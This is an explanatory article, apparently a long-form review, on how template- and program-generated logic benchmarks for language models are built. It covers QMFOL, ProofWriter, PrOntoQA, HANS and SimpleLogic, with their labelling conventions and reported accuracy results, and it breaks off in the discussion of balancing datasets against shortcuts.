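# Template-generated tests of logical reasoning in language models: what they control and what they lose in naturalness

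## What is a template-generated logic test, and why would anyone build one?

A template-generated logic test is a set of reasoning problems written by a computer program. The program builds each problem in formal logic, works out the answer, and puts the problem into English by filling the slots in fixed sentence patterns called *templates*, such as "If X is A, then X is B". Researchers give the problems to language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, and count how often a model's answer matches the *gold label*, the answer the test's makers treat as correct. A dataset whose items are generated by a program or a model rather than written by people is called a *synthetic dataset*.

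People who write logic problems by hand work slowly and make mistakes in the answers, and the problems they publish may already be in a model's training data. A program can generate any number of new problems with answers known in advance. However, the English often sounds unnatural, and readers may read meanings into small words ("or", "if", "some") that are not in the underlying formula.

### One small problem

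The following problem is a cut-down version of one that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson gave in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). As formulas, it has two rules, one fact and one query:

- ∀x (big(x) → rough(x))
- ∀x (rough(x) → green(x))
- big(Bob)
- Query: green(Bob)

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and "big" is a *predicate*, a property that a thing has or lacks. Turning the formulas into sentences is called *verbalization*. Templates verbalize this example as "Big people are rough. All rough people are green. Bob is big. True or false: Bob is green."

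The rules and the fact are the *premises*. Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they are true. Bob is big, so by the first rule he is rough, and by the second he is green. That takes two inference steps, so the problem has a *depth* of two. Adding "Young people are rough" would introduce a *distractor*, a premise that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. The entailment doesn't depend on the meaning of "big", so it would still hold if a *nonce word*, an invented word such as "wumpus", replaced it throughout.

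*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a recent problem generator, defines three labels. A conclusion is True if the premises entail it, False if they entail its negation, and Unknown if they entail neither. By these definitions, "Bob is green" is True and "Bob is not green" is False. Nothing in the premises concerns kindness, so the label for "Bob is kind" depends on which of two conventions the test follows. Under the *open-world assumption*, what nobody has stated or derived may still be true, so the label is Unknown. Under the *closed-world assumption*, the premises contain everything there is to know and whatever does not follow from them is false, so the label is False. People read a railway timetable in the closed way, concluding that there is no 3 a.m. train if none is listed, but they read a witness statement in the open way.

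| Query | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is green | True | True |
| Bob is not green | False | False |
| Bob is kind | False | Unknown |
| Bob is not kind | True | Unknown |

The last row shows a strange result of the closed-world convention, which labels Bob unkind because nothing mentions whether he is kind. Clark and colleagues, who used this convention, acknowledge the problem with an example. If the only premise is that my car does not work if it has no gas, their system concludes that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that there is gas in it. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) later released the same kind of problem under both conventions in *ProofWriter*. Their open-world version also allows negative facts and rules with negative conclusions, without which no simple positive statement could be labelled False. The same English can therefore have different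 gold labels, and a model that answers "unknown" may be reasoning correctly but using the wrong convention.

### Inference between ordinary sentences

Language researchers have long used a similar three-way split for everyday text. *Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the usual labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis can be inferred from the premise, *contradiction* if its negation can, and *neutral* otherwise. Its example of entailment pairs a premise about two women hugging each other with the hypothesis that they are showing affection.

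That inference is not logically valid, since people also hug out of politeness. Clark and colleagues stress that NLI admits whatever "a person would typically infer", including inferences that rest on unstated background knowledge and some that are unsound. Strict deduction is narrower. Sileo (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars*, puts formal problems into the NLI format. In one small example, the premises are that everyone who is happy is rich and that Mary is rich, and the hypothesis is that Mary is happy. The label is neutral, because the premises don't imply that everyone who is rich is happy.

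People disagree when they label sentence pairs by judgment. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 sentence pairs and had about 57,000 of them labelled by five people each. All five agreed on 58% of these, and no label got three votes on 2%. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous sentences rather than careless workers. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they describe the same event. A formula removes this ambiguity because its symbols show whether both lines refer to the same boat. This is a large part of the case for generating problems from logic.

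It does not eliminate interpretation, though. In logic, "some" has its *literal reading*, "at least one", which is compatible with "all". But a speaker who knows that every student passed would normally say "all", so a listener who hears "some students passed" concludes that not all of them did. This "not all" is an *implicature*, something a speaker suggests without its following logically. A sentence's *pragmatic reading* is its literal reading plus its implicatures. A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradiction, as in "Some students passed, in fact all of them", but cannot do the same with an entailment.

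The choice of reading can reverse a label. *LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) reprints an item from IMPPRES, a synthetic dataset about unstated meaning, with the premise "All teenagers criticize Guy" and the hypothesis "Some teenagers criticize Guy". Read literally, the premise entails the hypothesis, assuming that there are teenagers. The dataset labels the pair a contradiction, which is right on the pragmatic reading. Similar questions arise for *connectives*, the words that join statements, both logical ones such as "and", "or" and "if" and discourse ones such as "because" and "although". The program computes its answer exactly, but its makers must first decide what the English words mean.

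### Where the items come from

Fixed templates are the simplest source of test items. One template in LoNLI has the premise "{NAME1} and {NAME2} are {ADJ}" and the hypothesis "{NAME1} is {ADJ}", with the label entailment. Lists of names and adjectives fill the slots, and 363 such templates yield 363,000 items. The labels are reliable, but the sentences are all alike, and the program ignores what its predicates mean. Sileo gives examples of the results: problems in which being blue never conflicts with being green, problems in which "ugly" and "ugliest" are unrelated properties, and a generator whose output includes phrases like "the lard does hurtle pushup".

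A grammar allows more variety. It is a set of rules for assembling sentences from smaller pieces, often with several phrasings for one formula. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) uses a small grammar that can phrase the same rule as "All cats are carnivores" or "Every cat is a carnivore". Each rule in Sileo's larger grammar produces the formula and the English together. This grammar covers words such as "unless" and "nobody", and its predicates include enjoying wildlife photography and owning a smart TV.

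A language model can also do the writing. Zheng and colleagues give a model the formulas and a topic, such as food or university life, and it picks a meaning for each predicate and writes the text. Since a model can change the logic while improving the prose, a model then translates the text back into formulas, and a theorem prover (a program that checks what follows from what) recomputes the label. If the new label differs from the intended one, the process starts again.

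Human authors write richer language still, but they introduce errors of their own. Clark and colleagues paid online workers to reword template sentences. The facts that Alan is blue, rough and young became "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." This is much better English, but it changes "blue" from a colour to a mood. People can also write whole logic problems from scratch, as they did for the dataset FOLIO, but Zheng and colleagues object that this scales badly and allows inconsistencies.

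The last source is found text, which people wrote for their own purposes. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) mentions questions from search-engine logs and questions about courses from a university department's Facebook page. People really do write like this. But found text comes without a formula, so someone has to judge what follows from it, which brings back the boat problem. Many datasets mix their sources. For example, Bowman and colleagues used existing photo captions as premises and asked workers to write the hypotheses.

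### What the makers gain and what they give up

*Control* means varying one factor at a time while everything else stays the same. Saparov and He vary three factors: the number of inference steps (one, three or five), the order of the premises, and whether the categories are real and correctly arranged, real but scrambled, or invented. They generate 400 problems for each combination. If a model does worse on five steps than on three, with order and vocabulary unchanged, the length of the proof is the likely cause. School science questions don't support that kind of conclusion, because one question may require deduction, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to, and a wrong answer could come from any of these. Using a generator doesn't guarantee control. Zheng and colleagues say that most earlier generators make problems harder by adding rules, which makes it hard to lengthen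 the chain of reasoning without changing anything else.

*Balance* means that no label is more common than another and no word appears more often with one label than with another. Labels are easier to balance than words. Clark and colleagues match each true query with a false one made by negating a conclusion of the same depth, and they divide the queries that cannot be proved equally between the two labels, so a model that guesses gets 50%. Bowman and colleagues made their labels nearly even by asking each worker for one hypothesis per label. Yet *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that in the finished dataset negation was associated with contradiction, and gender-neutral references to people with entailment. A model can use such a *shortcut*, a surface or statistical cue that predicts the gold label, instead of reasoning. Someone building a templated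 test can at least go back and put "not" equally often under every label, as Tarunesh and colleagues set out to do.

One thing template-generated tests lose is *naturalness*, the degree to which a text resembles what people write or say. De Vries and colleagues quote a single generated question about whether a man's sibling married a certain woman, influenced three members of a film's crew, and influenced a director. The question is nearly unreadable, although every part of it is grammatical.

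*Ecological validity*, by contrast, is the degree to which a test result holds in the situations where people would use the ability. De Vries and colleagues list synthetic language and artificial tasks as separate faults, and their best example involves no synthetic language. Sighted workers wrote the questions for a large collection about images, which was partly inspired by the needs of blind people. They were asked to stump "a smart robot", and they wrote fluent questions to which they already knew the answers. Another project collected questions from blind people. These were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% were about text in the picture. Systems built for the first collection struggled with the second. The questions from real use were in some ways less polished, which is a reason not to confuse naturalness with good style.

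Better wording fixes only one of the two faults. Even if someone rewrote the problem about Bob as natural prose, nobody would need to know whether Bob is green. How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. De Vries and colleagues were writing about interfaces meant for people to use, and even they accept that artificial tasks can help in developing new ideas. They object to chasing small improvements on such tasks when nobody knows whether the improvements carry over to anything else.

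### From bAbI to PrOntoQA

The tests in this line of work date from 2015 to 2022, and their scores are for models from those years. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, February 2015) presented bAbI, a set of 20 toy tasks from Facebook AI Research. A simulation like an old text adventure moved characters and objects around, and a simple grammar turned commands such as "joe get football" into sentences, choosing among "picked up", "got", "grabbed" and "took". As in software testing, each task was meant to check one skill, as independently of the others as possible. One task tested basic deduction (sheep are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a sheep, what is Gertrude afraid of?). Another allowed the answer "maybe", similar to "Unknown" in later tests. The whole vocabulary was about 150 words, a limit that *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific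 Capabilities* (2025) describes as good for systematic evaluation but possibly bad for generalization.

Most bAbI tasks left the rules unstated, so a system had to learn from examples that someone who goes to the office is then in the office. RuleTaker, which Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in February 2020, included the rules in each problem and changed them from one problem to the next. After training on problems up to depth three, their model answered 97.6% of the depth-five questions correctly. ProofWriter, released by the same institute in December 2020, included the open-world labels described above and attached proofs to the answers, so that researchers could check a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Some of the deeper questions had more than 3,000 possible proofs.

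Saparov and He, at New York University, introduced PrOntoQA in October 2022. By then researchers were no longer training a model for each test. Saparov and He instead showed a general-purpose model eight solved problems and had it write out its reasoning for a ninth. The sentences in PrOntoQA are so regular that a program can turn them back into formulas, so they could check every step the model wrote. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of the steps by the best model they tried, a version of GPT-3, were valid. Its proofs usually went wrong when it took a valid step that led away from the query and failed to find its way back. In a less balanced version of the test, without distractors, the model got almost every label right, but it could have done so just by finding the one sentence that mentioned the property in the query.

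Researchers still use these datasets. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests current methods on both ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on the older templated problems. The generator they built goes to depth 20 with up to 20 distractors, and the eight models they tried in 2026 still became less accurate as the problems got larger.

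## How does a generator produce problems whose answers and difficulty are known?

A generator can plan a proof first and then write the premises the proof needs, or it can write premises more or less at random and use a theorem prover to work out what follows from them. Both methods give exact answers, but only the first can set the difficulty in advance, because it sets the length of each proof. QMFOL, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the first method, and its construction is short enough to follow by hand.

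### Building the rules

QMFOL uses *monadic first-order logic*, which has "every", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if", but only predicates about one thing at a time, so it can express "Ann is enrolled" but not "Ann teaches Ben". Every rule at the core of a problem has the same shape: one or more conditions joined by "and" imply one or more results joined by "or". Zheng and colleagues call this a *minimal rule* because it can't be split into smaller ones. The rule "anyone who is a student or a teacher gets a card" is not minimal, because it can be split into one rule for students and one for teachers.

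A minimal rule counts as one inference step, so its depth is 1. Its *width* is the number of "and"s and "or"s in it, and the width of a problem is the sum of the widths of its core rules.

To set a depth of D, the program first writes a chain of D rules, N0 → N1, N1 → N2 and so on, where each N stands for a predicate or its negation and each rule applies to everything under discussion. To set a width of W, it then picks a rule at random and adds a new predicate to it, either on the left with "and" or on the right with "or", and repeats this until it has added W predicates. These additions don't change the number of rules, so the program can vary the length of the chain and the number of connectives independently.

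Take a depth of 2 and a width of 1. The chain is N0 → N1 and N1 → N2. Suppose the program then picks the second rule and adds N3 with "and":

- N0 → N1
- N1 ∧ N3 → N2

In English, the topic could be students, with N0 meaning "has paid the fee", N1 "has a library card", N3 "has returned every book" and N2 "can borrow a laptop". The rules then become "Every student who has paid the fee has a library card" and "Every student who has a library card and has returned every book can borrow a laptop".

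The library card is an intermediate step, since one rule produces it and the other uses it as a condition. Leaving it out gives a single rule, N0 ∧ N3 → N2, which says that every student who has paid the fee and returned every book can borrow a laptop. Zheng and colleagues call this the *implicit rule*, and they can write it down for a problem of any size. The predicates that no rule produces go on the left, joined by "and", and the predicates that no rule uses as a condition go on the right, joined by "or". Deriving the implicit rule requires every rule in the chain, so a question about it tests the whole chain.

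### One conclusion for each label

The program next turns part of the implicit rule into a fact. If it chooses N3, the premises include "Every student has returned every book". Because that condition then always holds, the implicit rule shrinks to N0 → N2. All three labels come from this shorter rule.

| Label | Extra fact | Conclusion | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | ∀x (N0(x) → N2(x)) | Every student who has paid the fee can borrow a laptop |
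| False | none | ∃x (N0(x) ∧ ¬N2(x)) | There exists a student who has paid the fee and cannot borrow a laptop |
| Unknown | ∀x N2(x) | ∀x N0(x) | Every student has paid the fee |

The True conclusion is the shortened rule itself. An "every" rule is false only if something meets the condition but lacks the result, so the False conclusion states that there is such a student (∃x means "there is an x such that"). For the Unknown conclusion, the program reverses the rule. It adds the fact that every student can borrow a laptop, and the conclusion states that every student has paid the fee. Paying is enough to get a laptop, but there may be other ways to get one, so the premises don't show whether every student has paid.

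QMFOL can also make a conclusion Unknown by using an "or". If the rules had led from N0 to "N2 or N4", and N0 held for every student, each student would have N2 or N4 but nobody could tell which, so "Every student has N2" would be Unknown. In each case the label follows from how the program built the conclusion, and QMFOL uses its prover only to check the English.

The form of the conclusion varies with the label, a weakness that Zheng and colleagues do not discuss. True conclusions are "if" statements about everything, False ones begin with "there exists", and Unknown ones have neither feature. The paper's printed examples for the three labels fit this pattern. A model trained on such problems could learn to label the conclusion without reading the premises. The models evaluated in the paper had no such training, and their many errors on False problems suggest that they didn't use the pattern,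 but the pattern still complicates the comparison between labels.

### Adding distractors

QMFOL makes some distractors by copying a rule and replacing one of its predicates with a new one. From the first rule above it might make "Every student who lives on campus has a library card". No other premise mentions living on campus, so a reader can't apply this rule, even though it looks like another way to show that a student has a card. QMFOL makes other distractors by linking an existing predicate to between one and four new ones, as in "Every student who has a library card sings or plays chess". A reader can apply this rule but can't use the conclusion in any further step.

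Neither sentence changes the answer to the question about laptops. Each contains a predicate that occurs only once in the problem, and a solver that checked for this could discard such rules before reasoning. So the distractors mostly test whether a model can identify which premises connect to the question.

### The 2,880 problems

Zheng and colleagues generated problems with depths and widths of 5, 10, 15 and 20, and with 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 distractors. They used all three labels and four topics: food, animals, university life and mathematics. They included every combination of these values, which gives 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 960 configurations. The test has three problems for each configuration, or 2,880 in total. The premises appear in random order.

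The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the evaluation by Zheng and colleagues. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | All | True | False | Unknown | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 | 97.2 | 87.9 |
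| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 90.9 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 83.2 | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.2 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 67.2 | 76.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 | 68.1 | 54.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.03% right. GPT-5.4 got 97.40% with high reasoning effort and 60.31% with none. Problems of this size can no longer separate the strongest models, because their scores are close to 100%, but they still separate weaker ones. They also show how much accuracy a model loses when it answers without working through the problem first.

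### What the separate factors show

GPT-5.4 without reasoning and Qwen3-32B have similar overall accuracy, at 60% and 63%, but their errors are very different. Qwen3-32B makes mistakes on all three labels, while GPT-5.4 without reasoning gets only 11.9% of the False problems right and answers "Unknown" to nearly all the other False problems. Because it answers "Unknown" to about two-thirds of all the problems, its 92% accuracy on the Unknown ones is not evidence of skill. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 improves most on the False problems, which account for about three-quarters of the 37-point difference between the two settings.

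Most of the other models also do worst on problems whose answer is False. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models reason forwards from the premises, which leads straight to a True conclusion, whereas a False one requires them to notice a contradiction. When they find neither a proof nor a contradiction, they tend to answer "Unknown". In one example, GPT-5.4 with high effort wrote that the premises neither established nor ruled out the existence of a certain kind of animal, although they did rule it out. This explanation is plausible, but every False conclusion is also a "there exists" sentence, and the models may have trouble with those. To test the two explanations separately, a generator would have to produce some True conclusions with "there exists" and some False ones with "every".

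The distractor results are easier to interpret because each problem with distractors has a counterpart without them. Qwen3.5-27B beats DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode by about five points without distractors but trails it by about two with 20, a reversal that isn't visible in their overall scores of 92% and 91%. Distractors also make a problem longer, and length alone might confuse a model. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, the model whose accuracy fell the most with distractors. They added 600 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) of filler to the problems without distractors, about the length that 20 distractors add. The filler lowered accuracy only slightly, from 76.74% to 75.69%, while real distractors lowered it to 50.35%. In a minority of cases, a model failed the plain problem but solved the version with distractors. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to more careful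 thinking, though some of it could be chance.

Depth and width had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro or on GPT-5.4 with high effort. Qwen3.5-27B scored 9 points lower on problems with depth and width 20 than on those with depth and width 5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode scored 13 points lower. Both factors change between these two groups, so the drops don't show which factor caused them. The design allows the effects to be separated by comparing depths at a fixed width, or widths at a fixed depth, with 180 problems for each pair of values. The three problems in a single configuration are far too few to support any conclusion on their own.

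DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode answered 96.67% of the problems on university life correctly but only 77.92% of those on mathematics, although all four topics use the same logical structures and the topic should make no difference. On about 17% of the mathematics problems, the model failed even though it had solved the same structure in the other three topics. One problem had the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and asked whether it followed that no natural number is a Mersenne number (a power of two minus one). The model used the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "True", but the premises didn't include that fact, so the gold label was Unknown. Without the matched topics, this error would have looked like a failure of deduction. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did slightly better on mathematics than on any other topic, so mathematical wording isn't harder in general.

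### Sampling first and proving afterwards

Sileo's generator, Unigram-FOL, uses a grammar to produce between 1 and 32 premises and one hypothesis, without planning a proof. It discards self-contradictory sets of premises. The theorem prover Vampire then checks whether the remaining premises contradict the hypothesis or its negation. The label is entailment if they contradict the negation, contradiction if they contradict the hypothesis, and neutral if they contradict neither.

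This lets the grammar include anything the prover can handle. Sileo's grammar has relations between people, such as "likes" and "is a sibling of", and it has identity, which QMFOL lacks. It can state that Mary and Paul are the only people in the room, and the prover can then derive that everyone in the room is happy if Mary and Paul both are. Adding "unless" or "not everyone" takes only a new grammar rule, whereas adding a construction to a proof-planning generator requires working out how it behaves in a proof.

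Generating premises and hypotheses at random gives up control over difficulty. Random premises seldom have much to do with a random hypothesis, so neutral problems outnumber the others in Sileo's output by roughly ten to one, and many of the neutral ones are easy. To even out the labels, he trains a simple classifier to guess the label from counts of the logical operators, then discards the neutral problems it identifies most confidently. He also limits the number of problems with short proofs, measured by how many premises the prover used. These steps make the dataset harder on the whole, but users cannot set the program to produce a problem with a depth of 15, a width of 5 and 10 distractors, so an experiment like the one with QMFOL is not possible.

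Difficulty can still be measured after a problem is generated. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, also start from random formulas. Their program picks a connective, builds each of its parts the same way down to a set level of nesting, and rejects problems in which two formulas are identical. A prover then finds a proof, which may be much longer than necessary, so a second program removes unnecessary steps. The level of nesting describes the formulas, not the number of inference steps.

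*SLR* (Helff, Omar et al., 2025) uses sampling for a different task, in which the model has to discover a rule. A program first creates a hidden rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car". It then generates random trains and uses the rule to sort them into eastbound and westbound until it has the required number of each. The model is given the sorted trains and proposes a rule, which a program tests on all of them. Any rule that sorts every train correctly gets full marks, even if it differs from the hidden one. This is sensible because several rules may fit the same few trains, and accepting only the hidden rule would penalize the others.

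### Does a depth of five require five steps?

A planned five-step proof shows that five steps are enough to solve a problem, but a shorter proof may exist. Sileo objects that planning proofs can create an illusion of depth, because some inference steps undo others. For example, a proof can combine "A" and "B" into "A and B" and then derive "A" from that, which takes two steps and proves nothing new. He reports finding ProofWriter problems with a stated depth of five in which the answer was already among the premises.

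Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, later measured how common this is. They call a step *mandatory* if every possible proof contains it. ProofWriter did well, despite Sileo's earlier complaint. In a sample of 300 depth-five questions, the shortest proofs had about five steps, of which 4.74 on average were mandatory. FLD×2, a set of problems for training models in deduction, did much worse, with only about two mandatory steps in a depth-five problem. In ProverQA, where a prover checks each problem and a language model writes the English, the official chain of reasoning often used more premises than necessary, which overstates the difficulty. This was true of 8% of the easy problems and 54% of the hard ones.

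These counts depend on what one accepts as a step. Take a chain of five rules from a to f, with a given as a fact. If a solver may only apply one rule at a time to a known fact, it has to go through b, c, d and e in order, and every step is mandatory. If it may also merge rules, such as combining "if a then b" and "if b then c" into "if a then c", it can merge them in many different orders. Juran and colleagues count 42 such proofs, which have no step common to all of them but each use all the premises. QMFOL's core rules form chains like this, and the implicit rule no longer follows if any one of them is removed. A QMFOL depth of 20 is therefore best understood as 20 rules that a solver has to combine, in any order.

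A generator can also rule out alternative proofs from the start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, work backwards from several candidate conclusions and build a separate proof for each, ensuring that no other proof exists. They leave one proof intact and spoil one starting premise in each of the others. Each wrong answer then has an almost complete proof, so a model can't reject it just because it seems unrelated to the premises.

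Juran and colleagues also build proofs backwards and keep a problem only if every planned step is mandatory. On their problems, gpt-oss-120b with high reasoning effort got 90% right with one to three mandatory steps, 45% with four to seven, and 13% with 13 or more. The decline was similar with low effort. It remained when they compared only problems with similar numbers of premises, so the length of the text doesn't explain it. The model's wrong answers were nearly always "neutral", much as the weaker models' were on QMFOL. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all the same problems. The number of steps matters, but the point at which it starts to matter varies greatly between models.

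The meaning of depth is less clear for Unknown problems because they have no proof whose steps can be counted. Juran and colleagues make such a problem by deleting a premise from a proof and record the depth the proof would have had. They concede that this doesn't measure how hard it is to establish that nothing follows. In QMFOL, an Unknown problem of depth 20 likewise has 20 rules in its chain, but a solver might need to check all of them or might see the gap at once.

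## Does balancing a dataset stop models from using shortcuts?

Balancing removes the shortcuts that a dataset's makers have thought of, but a model trained on the dataset can still learn the ones they missed. The clearest evidence is a 2022 study in which researchers trained a model on templated logic problems until it answered almost all of them correctly. When they tested it on the same kind of problem, sampled by a different program, its accuracy fell nearly to chance on the problems that needed the most reasoning steps. Most models tested on logic today have not been trained on the test's problems, so whether their scores also depend on shortcuts is a separate question.

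### Templates that expose a shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used templates to test whether models relied on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. In MNLI, a large NLI dataset written by online workers, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. The training data has 2,158 pairs that fit this pattern and only 261 that break it. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap. It would correctly answer that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it would wrongly give the same answer if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge".

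Their test, HANS, has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. Word overlap gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the other half. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, Google's 2018 language model. All four answered "entailment" to nearly everything. Where that was wrong, they mostly scored below 10% (guessing would have scored 50%). BERT got 84% on MNLI's own test questions but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Online workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so they probably weren't relying on word overlap.

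Most of the models scored high on HANS after 30,000 similar examples were added to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Some of the improvement carried over to templates left out of the added data and to comparative sentences from another dataset. But when every passive sentence in the added data was paired with a hypothesis that didn't follow from it, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences with hypotheses that did follow. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "no entailment". A larger model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa, both trained further on MNLI, did about equally well on HANS.

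### SimpleLogic

People wrote MNLI, so its shortcuts could be a result of how people write. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, looked for shortcuts in problems that a program had generated from logic alone. Their problem set, SimpleLogic, is a stripped-down relative of RuleTaker. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and the predicates are adjectives from a list of 150, used without regard to their meaning. A rule has one to three conditions joined by "and" and a single result, and there is no negation. A small problem of this kind might be:

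- If tender, then homely.
- If homely, then proud.
- If proud and quaint, then careless.
- Alice is tender.

"Alice is proud" is True, at a depth of two. "Alice is careless" is False, because nothing shows that she is quaint and SimpleLogic uses the closed-world convention. The real problems have between 5 and 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules and depths from 0 to 6. *Forward chaining* solves all of them. It adds the result of every rule whose conditions are already known and repeats until nothing new appears.

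Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT is large enough to do this, by setting its internal numbers by hand. BERT processes a text in a stack of layers, 12 in the version they used. In their construction, the first layer turns each rule into a list of three conditions and a result, filling any empty places with dummy conditions that are always true. Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining, in two stages:

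1. Each condition receives a value of at least 0.8 if a fact or an earlier result has established it, and at most 0.2 if not.
2. The layer adds up the three values for each rule. Three true conditions give at least 2.4, while two true ones and a false one give at most 2.2. A cut-off between these sums therefore shows whether the rule applies.

A model with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem of depth n − 2 or less in this way. The hand-built BERT solved every problem up to depth 10. If a trained BERT fails at depth 6, lack of capacity is not the reason. But the proof doesn't show that training would find these settings.

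### Two ways of choosing the problems

Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers to draw training problems because giving every possible problem the same chance doesn't work. There are vastly more ways to build a large problem than a small one, so over 99.99% of such a sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

*Rule-Priority* picks the numbers of adjectives, rules and facts, fills in the rules and facts at random, chooses a query, and then computes the label by forward chaining. *Label-Priority* first assigns true or false to each adjective, then adds random rules and facts consistent with those values, so it never adds a rule whose conditions are all true and whose result is false. Either sampler can produce any SimpleLogic problem, and they differ only in how often they produce each kind.

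The researchers drew 560,000 problems from each sampler, 80,000 for each depth, and held some out for testing. They trained one BERT model on each sampler's problems and a third model on a mixture of the two. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
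| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
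| Both | Changed Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The model trained on Rule-Priority got 95.5% of new depth-six problems right when they came from the same sampler, but only 57.3% when they came from Label-Priority. Forward chaining works equally well on both, so the model can't have learned it reliably. The model trained on Label-Priority got only 66.9% of Rule-Priority problems right at depth one, and it did better at depth six than at depth two. This doesn't fit a model that can chain rules but loses track after a few steps, because its accuracy would fall steadily with depth.

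Training on both samplers seemed to solve the problem. But when the researchers changed Label-Priority slightly, so that it tended to generate examples with more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth six fell to 55.2%.

*Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reports similar behaviour on a different task, spotting contradictions such as "All p are q", "All q are s" and "Some p are not s". Models trained on random problems did best on chains of two statements and failed on longer ones. Those trained on a harder random selection did worse on chains shorter or longer than five. One model, trained on specially constructed chains of two to six, did just as well on chains of up to ten. But models trained on the constructed problems did poorly on random ones, so success on longer problems from the same generator is not enough to show that a model has learned the method.

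### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a SimpleLogic problem can make more adjectives provable, but it never makes a provable one unprovable. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. Problems with many rules therefore tend to have many provable adjectives, and a randomly chosen query is more likely to be True. Among the Rule-Priority problems, 49.9% of those with 38 rules were True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. A model could do much better than chance on the large problems by answering "True" without reading the rules.

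Zhang and colleagues argue that this relation between the number of rules and the label will appear in any sample that isn't designed to prevent it, and they found it in both of their samplers and in uniform sampling. The relation differs between samplers, which helps explain why a model that learned it from one did badly on the other. The argument also applies to tests with three labels, because adding premises can change Unknown to True or False but not the reverse, as long as the premises stay consistent.

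The number of facts is a cue for the same reason. Average rule length is also a cue, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. Cues can also be combined, and some combinations may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

### Balancing one cue, then several

To remove the rule-count cue, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many Rule-Priority problems as they needed, then discarded enough that about half of the remaining problems were True for every number of rules up to 80. They had to generate so many because False problems with 80 rules are rare and they wanted to keep the usual share of problems with many rules. Generating the 5.6 million problems took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They estimated that balancing up to 110 rules would require more than a hundred times the original number.

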